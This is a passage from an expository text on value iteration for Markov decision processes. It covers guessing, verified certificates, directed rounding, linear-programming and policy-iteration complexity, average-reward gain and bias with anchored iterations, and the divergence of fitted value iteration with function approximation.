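For the walker, a different kind of guess is more effective. Suppose we guess that the middle is worth γ and treat it as a final state with that payoff. The rest of the process is now easy, because the walker can no longer return to the middle and start again. Nine updates give the exact values of all the other places, and a tenth gives the middle the value

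g(γ) = (1 − 1/512)γ + 1/1024.

If g(γ) > γ, the guess was too low, and if g(γ) < γ, it was too high. So to prove that the true value lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005, we need two guesses with ten updates each.

The test works for any state in a process that always terminates. Without choices, g is a straight line whose slope is the probability of returning to the guessed state. This probability is less than 1, so g equals γ only at the true value. With choices, g is the maximum of several such lines and still equals γ at only one point.

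*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* turns this into an algorithm that halves the interval for the guessed state at each step. It also answers a theoretical question. All earlier variants of value iteration can need a number of updates that grows exponentially with the number of states N, and the walker's line, where every additional place doubles the work, shows why. For processes without choices, a fast graph search can select at most 9√N states to guess, so that every other state is within √N steps of a guessed or final state. The guesses are nested, since each guess for one state requires new guesses for the next. Even so, the total number of updates is at most

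(N · log(w/ε) / δ)^O(√N),

where w is the largest payoff and δ the smallest positive transition probability. For fixed w, ε and δ this grows more slowly than any exponential in N. It is an open question whether polynomial-time preprocessing can achieve the same for MDPs.

The practical version guesses far fewer states. It ran on all 636 problems of the benchmark set, 474 of which allowed a comparison with interval, optimistic and sound value iteration. In 305 of these, the choice of method hardly mattered, because all were either very fast or within 10% of one another. Guessing was fastest in 86, where it was on average 1.28 times as fast as sound value iteration and 2.71 times as fast as optimistic value iteration. One of the older methods was fastest in the remaining 83, where sound value iteration was 1.16 times as fast as guessing.

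### Certificates that another program can check

A program can contain errors even when the algorithm it implements is correct. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration contains an omission that affects one of the 78 models in the benchmark set, and that the model checker mcsta's implementation of interval iteration for rewards diverged on some inputs. One remedy is for the model checker to output its answer with a certificate, which is data that a much simpler program can use to confirm that the answer is right.

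Chatterjee and colleagues store only a vector x to certify upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target. The checker applies f once and tests whether f(x) ≤ x. This works for maximising and minimising agents, with or without end components.

Lower bounds need more, as the loop with u = (0.9, 0.9) showed. Besides a vector x with x ≤ f(x), the certificate contains the ranks mentioned earlier, a natural number r(s) or ∞ for each state. For a maximising agent, call an action admissible in s if the average of x over its successors is at least x(s). The checker then tests two further conditions:

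- r(s) is at least 1 plus the lowest rank that any admissible action can lead to, for every s outside the target.
- r(s) is finite wherever x(s) > 0, except in the target itself, where any rank will do.

For x = (0.9, 0.9), the exit from A is not admissible because it is worth only ½. The agent can then only move between A and B, so r(A) ≥ 1 + r(B) and r(B) ≥ 1 + r(A). No finite ranks satisfy both, so the checker rejects the claim. For x = (½, ½), the exit is admissible, and the ranks 1 for A and 2 for B pass the test.

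To see why this is enough, let the agent always take an admissible action that can lead to the lowest rank. Under this policy, every state with x(s) > 0 has a positive chance of reaching the target. Once we set the value of every state that cannot reach the target to 0, the policy's operator has only one fixpoint, the policy's return. Since x is at most its image under this operator, it is at most the policy's return, and hence at most the maximum return.

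For a minimising agent, the rank r(s) must be at least 1 plus the maximum, over all actions, of the lowest rank among the action's possible successor states. A finite rank then proves that the agent cannot be sure of avoiding the target.

For expected rewards, upper bounds also need ranks if, by the usual convention, a run that never reaches the target counts as infinite. In a loop with zero reward, x = 0 is a pre-fixpoint although the value is infinite, so the certificate must show that the target is reachable wherever it gives a finite value. Infinite values need proof too. If a process collects a reward of 1 per step and stops with probability ½, its equation is x = 1 + ½x, which both ∞ and the correct value, 2, satisfy. The certificate therefore uses a different kind of rank to show that the process can fail to reach the target.

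Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 problems with a time limit of 15 minutes. At least one of their two methods, policy iteration with exact fractions and a modified interval iteration, produced a valid certificate for 396 problems. Producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as policy iteration alone, and between 1.5 and 4 times as long as interval iteration alone. Storm usually timed out on models with more than ten million states.

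The checker is a separate program verified in Isabelle/HOL. It takes a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for models with a million, and much of that time is spent reading the input. Adding this check roughly doubled the total time for policy iteration. The checks exposed bugs in the new code before any user saw a certificate. They do not cover the step that builds the MDP from the user's description, so an error there would yield a valid certificate for the wrong process.

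### Rounding

Park induction requires f(u) ≤ u to hold exactly. Suppose a process reaches the goal in one step with probability ⅓ and otherwise fails. A computer that rounds to the nearest three decimals stores the upper bound ⅓ as 0.333, which is too low and is not a pre-fixpoint, since f(0.333) = ⅓. Double precision reduces the rounding error but does not remove it, and near the solution the margin between u and f(u) can be as small as that error.

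Chatterjee and colleagues check certificates with exact fractions, so a rounding error can invalidate a certificate but cannot make a false one pass. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, and two changes reduced their number. The first is to round upper bounds up and lower bounds down. The second is to replace f(x) with (1 − α)x + αf(x), which moves only a fraction α of the way from x to f(x). The new function has the same pre-fixpoints as f, because (1 − α)x + αf(x) ≤ x simplifies to f(x) ≤ x. But iterating it eventually makes the values move strictly in one direction, which leaves a margin for rounding errors. The best combination used both changes, with α = 0.95. A smaller α slows convergence.

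Kohlen and colleagues use the same directed rounding in their verified interval iteration. The rounding works because the Bellman operator only adds, multiplies by non-negative numbers and takes maxima or minima, which all preserve order. It would fail with negative numbers. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2)·(−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1·1 = 1. The method also rounds the transition probabilities, down for the lower sequence and up for the upper one.

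The proof guarantees that the true value lies between the two results whenever the program stops, but not that the results are close together, since rounding can keep them apart. In tests on 49 problems with between one million and 100 million states, the bounds always came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The verified code was about as fast as two unverified implementations and used about 20% more memory than the standard one. Unverified code still reads the model and merges its end components.

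### The smallest pre-fixpoint as a linear programme

Instead of guessing a pre-fixpoint, we can ask for the smallest one. The condition f(u) ≤ u requires the maximum over all actions to be at most u(s), which is the case exactly when every action satisfies

u(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ · sum over s′ of T(s,a,s′) u(s′).

These inequalities are linear in u, so minimising the sum of all u(s) subject to them and to u ≥ 0 is a linear programme. If the returns are finite, its only optimal solution is the least fixpoint μf. This is because μf satisfies the constraints, and every other pre-fixpoint is at least as large in each state and larger in at least one, so its sum is larger.

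For the undiscounted boat, the linear programme minimises u(h) + u(c) subject to u(h) ≥ 3, u(h) ≥ 2 + u(c) and u(c) ≥ ½u(h). The last two constraints give u(h) ≥ 2 + ½u(h), so u(h) ≥ 4 and u(c) ≥ 2, and (4, 2) satisfies all three. For the loop with an exit worth 2, the constraints are u(A) ≥ 2, u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(A). Both (5, 5) and (1000, 1000) satisfy them, but (2, 2) has the smallest sum. Solving the linear programme therefore gives the right solution without merging end components.

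For a minimising agent, f(u) ≤ u requires only one action in each state to satisfy its inequality, which is not a linear condition. Reversing the inequalities and maximising the sum avoids this problem but yields the greatest fixpoint, so spurious fixpoints must be removed first.

Linear programming can solve MDPs exactly in polynomial time, while value iteration may need exponentially many updates just to approximate the answer. Value iteration is still the preferred method in model checkers. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* explains that its memory use is proportional to the size of the model and that it can work on compressed representations of very large models. No comparable method based on linear programming is known.

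### How hard is an exact solution?

The classical polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming perform more arithmetic operations when the input numbers have more digits, so they are not strongly polynomial. Policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor γ, but the bound on its number of operations grows as γ approaches 1.

Zhong and Ye (2026) prove in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that this dependence on γ is unavoidable even when transitions are deterministic. They construct deterministic discounted MDPs, with at most two actions per state, on which the number of rounds of policy iteration grows exponentially with the number of states. Exponential examples with random transitions had been known for over a decade, but the best previous lower bound for deterministic processes was quadratic.

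In their construction, policy iteration works as a binary counter. Some states represent the digits of a number, with one action for 0 and the other for 1, and the remaining states detect whether all lower digits are 1, in which case the next digit has to flip. Each increase of the number improves the policy, so policy iteration runs through an exponentially long sequence of numbers. A counter with d digits takes 118d + 9 states. The discount factor differs from 1 by less than 4^(−N), where N is the number of states, so this does not contradict the bound for fixed γ. Writing down such a γ takes about 2N binary digits plus those for the rewards, and the length of the whole input is proportional to at most N². Policy iteration is therefore not a polynomial-time algorithm when γ is part of the input. The number of rounds still grows faster than any polynomial even if all rewards are integers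 from 0 to 88.

The difficulty comes from changing the actions in all states at once. Dantzig's rule, from the simplex method for linear programming, changes the action only in the state where this brings the largest improvement, then evaluates the new policy. Post and Ye proved in 2015 that it is strongly polynomial for deterministic discounted MDPs, whatever the discount factor. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to coordination, because ordinary policy iteration chooses the best action for each state as if the actions in the other states would stay the same, then changes them all together.

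It was not known whether MDPs with random transitions and an arbitrary discount factor had a strongly polynomial algorithm until November 2026, when OpenAI found one for linear programming in general. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm for linear programming one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The result applies to MDPs through the linear programme above, which has one variable per state and one constraint per available action. The optimal return of any finite MDP with non-negative rewards and finite returns can therefore be computed exactly, with or without discounting, in a number of operations polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. A graph search then gives an optimal policy by ranking tied actions as described earlier.

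OpenAI's other result of the same week concerns the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the region that the constraints define. In some regions, even the shortest such path between two corners is longer than any polynomial in the number of constraints. So no version of the method that visits only corners can be polynomial for all linear programmes, although Huiberts points out that practical implementations do not work that way. Discounted MDPs do not have this particular problem, because the corners in the dual form of their linear programme correspond to policies, and we can turn any policy into any other in at most N steps by changing the action in one state at a time.

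## A machine that runs for ever: average reward when no finite fixpoint exists

Without discounting, the repairable machine never stops earning. With the same actions and rewards as before, its Bellman operator is

f(v)(w) = max(1 + 0.9 v(w) + 0.1 v(b), 0.8 + v(w))

f(v)(b) = max(v(w), v(b))

No real vector v is a fixpoint, because the second line would require v(b) ≥ v(w), and then the first line would give f(v)(w) ≥ 1 + v(w). Value iteration from zero gives (1, 0), (1.9, 1), (2.81, 1.9), (3.719, 2.81) and so on. The values grow without limit, but the value of the working state rises by 1, 0.9, 0.91 and 0.909, and these increments approach 10/11. This limit is the best average reward per step, because a machine that the operator always runs and repairs works for ten steps out of eleven on average.

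### Gain and bias

Suppose that after k updates the values are close to kg + h, where the number g is the long-run reward per step and the vector h records the lasting advantage of each state. Another update should turn kg + h into (k + 1)g + h. Adding a constant to every value raises f by the same constant, so this requires

g + h = f(h).

Here g is the gain and h is the bias. For the machine, set h(w) = 0 and suppose that running and repairing are best. Then g = 1 + 0.1 h(b) and g + h(b) = 0, which gives g = 10/11 and h = (0, −10/11). The assumption is right, because servicing would give only 0.8 in the first equation instead of 10/11, and leaving the machine broken would give −10/11 in the second instead of 0. An operator who starts with a broken machine stays 10/11 behind one who starts with a working machine for ever, because the repair uses up one step of average reward.

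The discounted problem leads to the same number. For γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, multiplying the working machine's return by 1 − γ gives 0.917, 0.9099 and 0.90917.

Let F be the map f − g, which subtracts g from every entry of f. The biases are its fixpoints. F is non-expansive because f is, and subtracting a constant changes no distance. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that F is not a contraction in any norm. A contraction has at most one fixpoint, but if h is a fixpoint of F, so is h + c for every constant c. For the machine, the fixpoints are exactly the vectors (c, c − 10/11).

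Other processes have more solutions. Suppose that in each of two states the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the other state for a reward of 0. The gain is 1, and every h whose two entries differ by at most 1 is a bias. According to *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026), the solutions have one degree of freedom in a unichain MDP, where each policy has only one set of states in which the process can end up. They generally have more in a weakly communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. In such an MDP, the gain is the same in every state.

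### Finding the gain from diverging values

Since fᵏ(h) = h + kg and f is non-expansive, fᵏ(x) is never further from h + kg than x is from h. Dividing by k shows that (fᵏ(x) − x)/k differs from g by at most 2‖x − h‖/k. This is a slow way to find the gain. For the broken machine, it takes 827 updates from x = 0 to get within 0.001 of g.

The last change is a much better estimate. Let m and M again be the smallest and largest entries of f(v) − v. The argument from the discounted problem, now with γ = 1, gives v + jm ≤ fʲ(v) ≤ v + jM for every j, so the gain lies between m and M. The policy π that attains the maximum at v satisfies f_π(v) = f(v) ≥ v + m, so it also earns at least m per step. We can therefore stop once the span M − m is at most ε and use π, which loses at most ε per step. The machine's fourth update raises the two values by 0.909 and 0.91, so the gain is already known to within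 0.001.

Relative value iteration keeps the numbers small by subtracting the value of one fixed state from every state's value after each update. If the fixed state is the working state, the vectors are (0, −1), (0, −0.9), (0, −0.91) and so on. They converge to the bias, and the subtracted amounts, 1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.909 and so on, converge to the gain.

### Two states that swap places

The stopping rule never applies to a process that alternates between states A and B and earns 1 whenever it leaves A. Its operator is f(v)(A) = 1 + v(B), f(v)(B) = v(A), and its gain is ½. Starting from (0, 0), value iteration gives (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), .... The changes alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so M − m is always 1. Subtracting the gain does not help, because F = f − ½ maps (0, 0) to (½, −½) and (½, −½) back to (0, 0).

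Moving halfway from (0, 0) to (½, −½) leads to (¼, −¼), which is a fixpoint of F. The mixture ½x + ½f(x) is the Bellman operator of a process that stays in its current state half the time and gives half the rewards, which halves the gain and removes the periodicity. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2017) uses such self-loops to make the span rule stop on every communicating MDP.

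### Averaging and anchoring

Two general methods find approximate fixpoints of a non-expansive map F that has at least one fixpoint x*. Krasnoselskii–Mann iteration moves a fraction α of the way to the new value, and Halpern iteration mixes the new value with the starting vector, the anchor:

xₖ = (1 − α)xₖ₋₁ + αF(xₖ₋₁)

xₖ = λₖx₀ + (1 − λₖ)F(xₖ₋₁), with λₖ tending to 0

We measure progress by the residual ‖F(xₖ) − xₖ‖, and write κ for the initial distance ‖x₀ − x*‖.

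For averaging with α = ½, the residual is at most 4κ/√(πk), where π is the circle constant. This follows from a theorem in *On the rate of convergence of Krasnosel'skiĭ-Mann iterations* (Cominetti, Soto and Vaisman, 2012), which also covers values of α that vary from step to step. The proof writes each iterate as a weighted average of x₀ and the earlier values F(xᵢ). To compare two iterates, we cancel what they share and pair up the rest. Two paired terms F(xᵢ) and F(xⱼ) are no further apart than xᵢ and xⱼ, so we can compare xᵢ and xⱼ instead and repeat. A branch of this recursion contributes nothing if the two indices meet, and at most 2κ if the smaller index gets back to the start first.

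Cominetti and colleagues describe this as a race in which a fox chases a hare to its burrow. For neighbouring iterates, the hare's chance of escape, divided by α, is the probability that a symmetric random walk stays non-negative for k steps, which falls like 1/√k. The constant cannot be improved, because *Sharp convergence rates for averaged nonexpansive maps* (2016) constructs maps in the supremum metric that come arbitrarily close to the bound.

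Halpern iteration has a better guarantee, and the proof is short. Every iterate stays within κ of x*, because it is a mixture of x₀ and a value of F. Let dₖ = ‖xₖ − xₖ₋₁‖. Subtracting two successive steps gives

xₖ₊₁ − xₖ = (1 − λₖ₊₁)(F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁)) + (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)(F(xₖ₋₁) − x₀).

The first difference on the right is at most dₖ and the second at most 2κ. With λₖ = 2/(k + 2), multiplying by (k + 2)(k + 3) yields

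(k + 2)(k + 3)dₖ₊₁ ≤ (k + 1)(k + 2)dₖ + 4κ.

So (k + 1)(k + 2)dₖ grows by at most 4κ per step. Since it is at most 4κ for k = 1, it is at most 4κk for all k ≥ 1, and therefore dₖ ≤ 4κ/(k + 2). The residual is at most λₖ · 2κ + (1 − λₖ)dₖ ≤ 8κ/(k + 2).

With the classical weights λₖ = 1/(k + 1), the same calculation gives only a bound of order log k / k, and *Stochastic Halpern iteration in normed spaces and applications to reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that this rate is tight in general normed spaces.

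Averaging needs 50,930 updates to guarantee a residual of 0.01κ, while Halpern iteration needs fewer than 800. But these are worst-case counts. In the swapping process, averaging is exact after one step, while the residual of Halpern iteration from (0, 0) is still 1/(2k + 2) after any even number k of steps.

Halpern iteration is also sensitive to errors in F. *Optimal Oracle Complexity of Dual Halpern Iteration in Normed Spaces* (Jongmin Lee, 2026) compares it with a variant that has the same guarantee when F is exact. The variant fixes the number of steps K in advance and updates by a multiple of F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₋₁). With K = 1000, if every evaluation of F may be wrong by up to e, the errors add 1,333e to the bound for Halpern iteration but only 24e to the bound for the variant.

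### What a small residual leaves open

Every bias of the machine has residual 0, so the residual cannot identify a particular one. In finite dimensions, averaging converges to some fixpoint, but which one depends on the start. In a Hilbert space, where distances behave as in Euclidean geometry, Halpern iteration converges to the fixpoint nearest the start. For general normed spaces, *Quantitative results for Halpern iterations of nonexpansive mappings* (2013) gives a rate only for the residual. This is a serious gap when computing total reward. In the loop whose exit gives reward 2, both methods stay at the false solution (5, 5) if they start there.

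As with the rarely moving state, a point with a small residual can be far from every fixpoint. Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, consider a state s that gives no reward and leads with probability p to a state t, which gives reward 1 at every step for ever. The gain of s is 1 for every p > 0, but 0 for p = 0. The bias of s is 1/p below that of t, since the agent waits 1/p steps on average to reach t. For p = 10⁻⁶, the vector with x(t) = 0 and x(s) = −999,000 has a residual of 0.001, yet the nearest fixpoint is 500 away.

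For average reward, this does no harm when the gain is the same everywhere. If the residual at x is ε and π attains the maximum at x, then f_π(x) ≥ x + g − ε, so π loses at most ε per step. But the slow process still affects the convergence rates through κ. Starting from zero, κ is 500,000, and Halpern iteration needs about four billion updates to guarantee a residual of 0.001. Plain value iteration reaches that residual after 6.9 million updates, because its last change to the value at s is the probability of having reached t.

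### Why both 1/k and geometric rates are right

An algorithm for average reward cannot apply F directly because g is unknown. If the gain is the same in every state, it can apply f instead. Each iterate then differs from the one F would have produced by the same constant in every entry, which changes neither f(x) − x nor the greedy policy. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, use this to show that after k updates, f(x) is within 4κ/√(πk) of x + g with averaging and within 8κ/(k + 1) with anchoring.

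Lee and Ryu also prove that the second rate is optimal up to a factor of 8. For every k there is a unichain process with k + 2 states and no choices in which the error after k updates is at least κ/(k + 1). This holds for every method that builds its iterates from the starting vector and the differences f(xᵢ) − xᵢ computed so far. They conclude that the right rates for average reward are of order 1/k, unlike the rates γᵏ of discounted problems.

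*Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In a process with n states, plain value iteration shrinks the span of the error by a fixed factor ι < 1 every n² updates. This result assumes that there is only one optimal policy, and that the process under it ends up in a single set of states and has no fixed rhythm like that of the swapping states. The repairable machine satisfies these assumptions. With discounting, the factor over n² updates is ιγ^(n²), so convergence is faster than γ alone would suggest.

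A corridor of 100 states shows how the two results are compatible. Each state leads to the next with reward 0, and the last state repeats for ever with reward 1 per step. The gain is 1 everywhere, but in value iteration from zero the reward moves back only one state per update. The first state's value therefore stays at 0 for 99 updates. From the 100th update on, every state's value rises by 1 per update, which equals the gain, so the error is zero. No method in Lee and Ryu's class can do better during the first 98 updates, because the values of the first two states are still equal. With n states, their lower bound covers at most n − 2 updates, whereas Mustafin and colleagues' first guaranteed reduction comes after n² updates.

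The choice of metric cannot account for the difference, although Mustafin and colleagues give it as a second explanation. They measure the span, while Lee and Ryu use the supremum metric. The gain lies between the smallest and largest entries of f(x) − x, so the largest error is at most the span of f(x) − x, and the span is at most twice the largest error. If one shrinks geometrically, so does the other.

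Geometric convergence in the long run was not new either. Lee and Ryu credit Schweitzer and Federgruen with proving it in the 1970s, even for processes in which the gain differs between states. Mustafin and colleagues add a common analysis of the discounted and undiscounted cases, with an explicit number of updates after which the span must have shrunk. But ι depends on the process and can be extremely close to 1, as with the state that the process leaves with probability 10⁻⁶. The 1/k bound may then be stronger than the geometric one for a moderate number of updates.

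The assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Adding self-loops removes periodicity, and small changes to the rewards can break ties between policies. According to Mustafin and colleagues, the optimal policy then has a single set of states in which the process eventually stays, provided that the agent can reach every state from every other under some policy. Their analysis does not cover processes with a region that no policy can leave and a better region elsewhere.

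### When the gain differs between states

Suppose that in state s the agent must choose once and for all between two jobs. The first, L, pays 5 on signing and then 1 per step. The second, R, pays nothing on signing and then 2 per step. The gain is 2 in s and R but 1 in L, so it is now a vector, and it has to satisfy two equations:

g(s) = max over a of [ sum over s′ of T(s,a,s′) g(s′) ]

g(s) + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + sum over s′ of T(s,a,s′) h(s′) ]

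The first equation determines which states the agent should head for, and the second determines how it should collect reward once there. Any difference in gain eventually outweighs any single reward, so the agent must compare gains first and use the second equation only to choose among actions that tie for the highest gain.

A small residual therefore no longer guarantees a good greedy policy. With the order s, L, R, the vector x = (−2, −5, 0) satisfies f(x) = x + (2, 1, 2) exactly, but both jobs attain the maximum in s. If we raise x(L) to −4.99, the residual is only 0.01, but the greedy policy takes the signing bonus and then earns 1 less per step than the optimal policy for ever.

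Lee and Ryu's anchored method handles such processes, but their bound applies only after a number of updates proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest positive amount by which a single action can lower the expected gain. If an action leads to a worse region with probability one in a million, Δ is tiny and the number of updates is very large.

Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, remove this delay for the residual with an algorithm in two phases:

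1. Apply f to the starting vector x₀ n times, and estimate the gain as ĝ = (xₙ − x₀)/n.
2. Run Halpern iteration for n steps with the map f − ĝ, using xₙ as the anchor.

After the first phase, xₙ is close to ng + h. With n = 100, job R is ahead of job L by 100, and a bonus of 5 no longer matters. Anchoring at xₙ preserves this lead during the second phase.

For large n, the final residual is at most about 13κ/n, where κ is the distance from x₀ to a bias that satisfies both equations. This bound has the same order as for processes with a single gain, and it disproves a conjecture by Lee and Ryu. The loss of the resulting policy is at most about (13 + 10D/3)κ/n, where D is the largest expected number of times any policy can take an action that lowers the expected gain. In the example, D = 1 because the agent can take the wrong job only once. In general, D is at most 1/Δ and can be far smaller.

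Zurek and Chen also use anchoring for discount factors close to 1. They run Halpern iteration for about 1/(1 − γ) steps and then switch to plain value iteration. With γ = 0.999, the bound on the residual after 999 updates is 0.004κ, compared with 0.74κ for plain value iteration. However, the bound on the error in the values is 1,000 times the residual bound, or 4κ. The method therefore helps much more when the goal is a good average reward than when it is the discounted return itself.

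### A stopping rule that fails

In the example of the two jobs, the changes tend to (2, 1, 2). Their span tends to 1, so the stopping rule M − m ≤ ε is never met for small ε. The example is also a counterexample to a conjecture by Martin Puterman, in a standard textbook on MDPs, that for general MDPs one could stop once the span hardly changes from one update to the next. Value iteration from zero gives (5, 1, 2), (6, 2, 4) and (7, 3, 6). The second and third changes are both (1, 1, 2), so Puterman's rule would stop there and give s a gain of 1 instead of 2. The better job takes over only in the seventh update, when its extra pay first exceeds the bonus.

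Ashok and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a two-state example, which shows that it fails even when the gain is the same in every state. The iterates start with (0, 0), (0.9α, α) and (1.8α, 2α). We get these values if the agent earns 0.9α per step by staying in the first state and α by staying in the second, and can move between them with no reward. The first two changes agree, so the rule stops with a gain of 0.9α for the first state, although the true gain is α. The error grows with α, so it can be arbitrarily large for any threshold. A stricter rule, which requires the change in every state to settle, fails on the same example. The original span rule is safe here because it does not stop until the 11th update, when moving from the first state becomes better than staying there and both changes become α.

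For general MDPs, Ashok and colleagues again use end components. All states in a maximal end component have the same gain, so the span rule works there once added self-loops remove any periodicity. The method then merges each component into one state and gives it an extra action, "stay", which leads to a goal with probability equal to the component's gain divided by the largest reward, and otherwise to a failure state. A state's gain is the largest reward times its maximum probability of reaching the goal in this merged model, which interval iteration can compute with a guaranteed error bound.

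In the two-job example, the largest reward is 5, so staying in L succeeds with probability 0.2 and staying in R with probability 0.4. The best choice in s succeeds with probability 0.4, which gives the correct gain of 2. The signing bonus affects the calculation only by setting the scale.

A second version of the algorithm refines its estimate of a component's gain only when simulated runs show that the component matters. If the agent can reach a component with probability at most 0.001 and no reward exceeds 20, the component contributes at most 0.02 to the result. If the permitted error is 0.1, the algorithm need not examine it. The new methods were faster than MultiGain, a tool that solves the problem exactly by linear programming, on nearly every model tested, including models of network protocols, a virus and a stock-market investor.

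## A two-state fit that diverges: value iteration with approximated values

In Tetris, a state consists of the falling piece and a wall of bricks, which can occupy any of 200 squares. With seven kinds of piece, that makes about 10⁶¹ combinations, too many to store a value for each. In *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) therefore described a wall only by its height and its number of holes. Heights from 0 to 20 and hole counts from 0 to 200 give 4,221 pairs, and all walls with the same pair share one value.

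Each update of value iteration then has two steps. The first applies the Bellman operator f, usually only at a sample of states. The second applies a fit M, which replaces the results with values that the stored numbers can represent. This method, called fitted value iteration, looks for a fixpoint of the combined map v ↦ M(f(v)) rather than of f. The combined map need not be a contraction, even with discounting.

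### Why least squares diverges

In an example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The approximation uses a single number w and assigns the value w to state 1 and 2w to state 2. Setting w = 0 gives the true values exactly.

Applying f to (w, 2w) gives (2γw, 2γw). Unless w = 0, no new number w′ produces two equal values, so least squares picks the w′ that minimises

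(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, or w′ = (6/5)γw. If γ exceeds 5/6, w grows without limit from any start except 0. With γ = 0.9, it grows by 8% per update, and from w = 1 it passes 2,000 within 100 updates. Exact value iteration from the same start, (1, 2), gives (1.8, 1.8), then (1.62, 1.62), and converges to 0.

When γ > 5/6, the combined map still has 0 as its only fixpoint, but the iteration moves away from it. *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point* (2010) points out that methods that solve the fixpoint equation directly find 0. At γ = 5/6, every w is a fixpoint.

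Taking smaller steps does not prevent divergence. If we move only a fraction α of the way to the new value, each update multiplies w by 1 + α(1.2γ − 1), which is above 1 whenever 1.2γ is. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) describes the traditional view that temporal-difference learning takes one step towards each new target, while fitted Q-iteration completes the fit. In this example, both methods diverge for γ > 5/6.

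The iteration diverges because the fit can increase distances in the supremum metric. It sends (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.2), so a vector at distance 1 from zero ends up at distance 1.2. Least squares never increases Euclidean distance, and the Euclidean length of this vector falls from 1.41 to 1.34. But f is not a contraction in Euclidean distance. With γ = 0.9 it sends (0, 1), which has length 1, to (0.9, 0.9), which has length 1.27. To conclude that the combined map is a contraction, we would need a single metric in which f is a contraction and the fit never increases distance.

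The weights of the two states matter too. If state 1 has weight p in the sum of squares and state 2 has weight 1 − p, the update becomes

w′ = γw · (4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p).

For every p > 0 the fraction is above 1, so the iteration diverges once γ is close enough to 1. It converges for p = 0, which is also the long-run share of time the process spends in state 1, since it never returns there. For a fixed policy, weighting states by their long-run frequencies prevents linear fits like this one from diverging. An agent that is still choosing its policy does not know these frequencies, and they change whenever the policy does.

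### Fits that keep the contraction

If f is a contraction with factor γ and M is non-expansive in the same metric, then

‖M(f(u)) − M(f(v))‖ ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖.

The combined map is then a contraction too, and by Banach's theorem the iteration converges to its only fixpoint from every start. Gordon's (1995) *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* used this argument to prove convergence for a wide class of fits he called averagers. An averager gives each state a weighted average of the updated values at certain sample states, with fixed non-negative weights that sum to at most 1. If two inputs differ by at most d everywhere, so do their averages. Examples are the mean over the k nearest sample states, interpolation between grid points, and state aggregation, which gives all states in a group the same average.

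A linear fit, written as a matrix, is non-expansive in the supremum metric exactly when the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. Lizotte uses this test in *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation*. In the two-state example the rows are (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), and the second adds up to 1.2. Adding a constant term to the regression does not solve the problem. When we fit a straight line to values at the points 0, 1 and 2, the fitted value at 0 has weights 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6. These weights add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 4/3.

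Lizotte's remedy restricts least squares to fits that pass the test. In the two-state example this replaces 5w′ = 6γw with 6w′ = 6γw, so each iteration multiplies w by γ, but the fit becomes less accurate. In a variant where every step earns 1, each step from state 2 ends the process with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.95, the true values are 7.55 and 6.90. Ordinary least squares diverges, while the restricted fit converges to 4.41 and 8.82. Its largest error is 3.1, but no choice of w could reduce that below 2.7, because the approximation always gives state 2 twice the value of state 1.

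Gordon also observed that an approximate algorithm for one environment can be an exact algorithm for another. For an averager, the other environment is an MDP in which an agent in state s first jumps to a sample state, with the fit's weights as probabilities, and chooses its action there. If the weights sum to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the process stops. The combined map is the Bellman operator of this MDP, so it is monotone as well as a contraction.

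Without discounting, these jumps can mean that a process is no longer certain to terminate. The wearing machine, for example, has value 4 when new and 3 when old. If both states are in one group that copies the updated value of the new machine, each update changes the group's value from c to 1 + c, so the values grow for ever. In the changed process, every old machine becomes new again before anyone can scrap it. Gordon extends his result to processes that always terminate in *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, but the fit must then be non-expansive in the weighted metric that makes f a contraction. This fit is not, because it turns (4, 3), whose weighted distance from zero is 1, into (4, 4), whose distance is 4/3.

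### How accurate is aggregation?

Suppose γ < 1, and let D be the largest difference in optimal return between two states in the same group. Then aggregation ends up with values within D/(1 − γ) of the optimal return v* in every state.

The proof applies Park induction to a function u that gives every state in a group the group's smallest v* plus D/(1 − γ). Then u ≤ v* + D/(1 − γ), and therefore f(u) ≤ v* + γD/(1 − γ). The average of f(u) over a group is at most the group's largest v* plus γD/(1 − γ). The largest v* is at most D above the smallest, and D + γD/(1 − γ) = D/(1 − γ), so the average is at most u. Hence u is a pre-fixpoint of the combined map, and the map's fixpoint is at most u. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the lower bound, which is valid because there is only one fixpoint.

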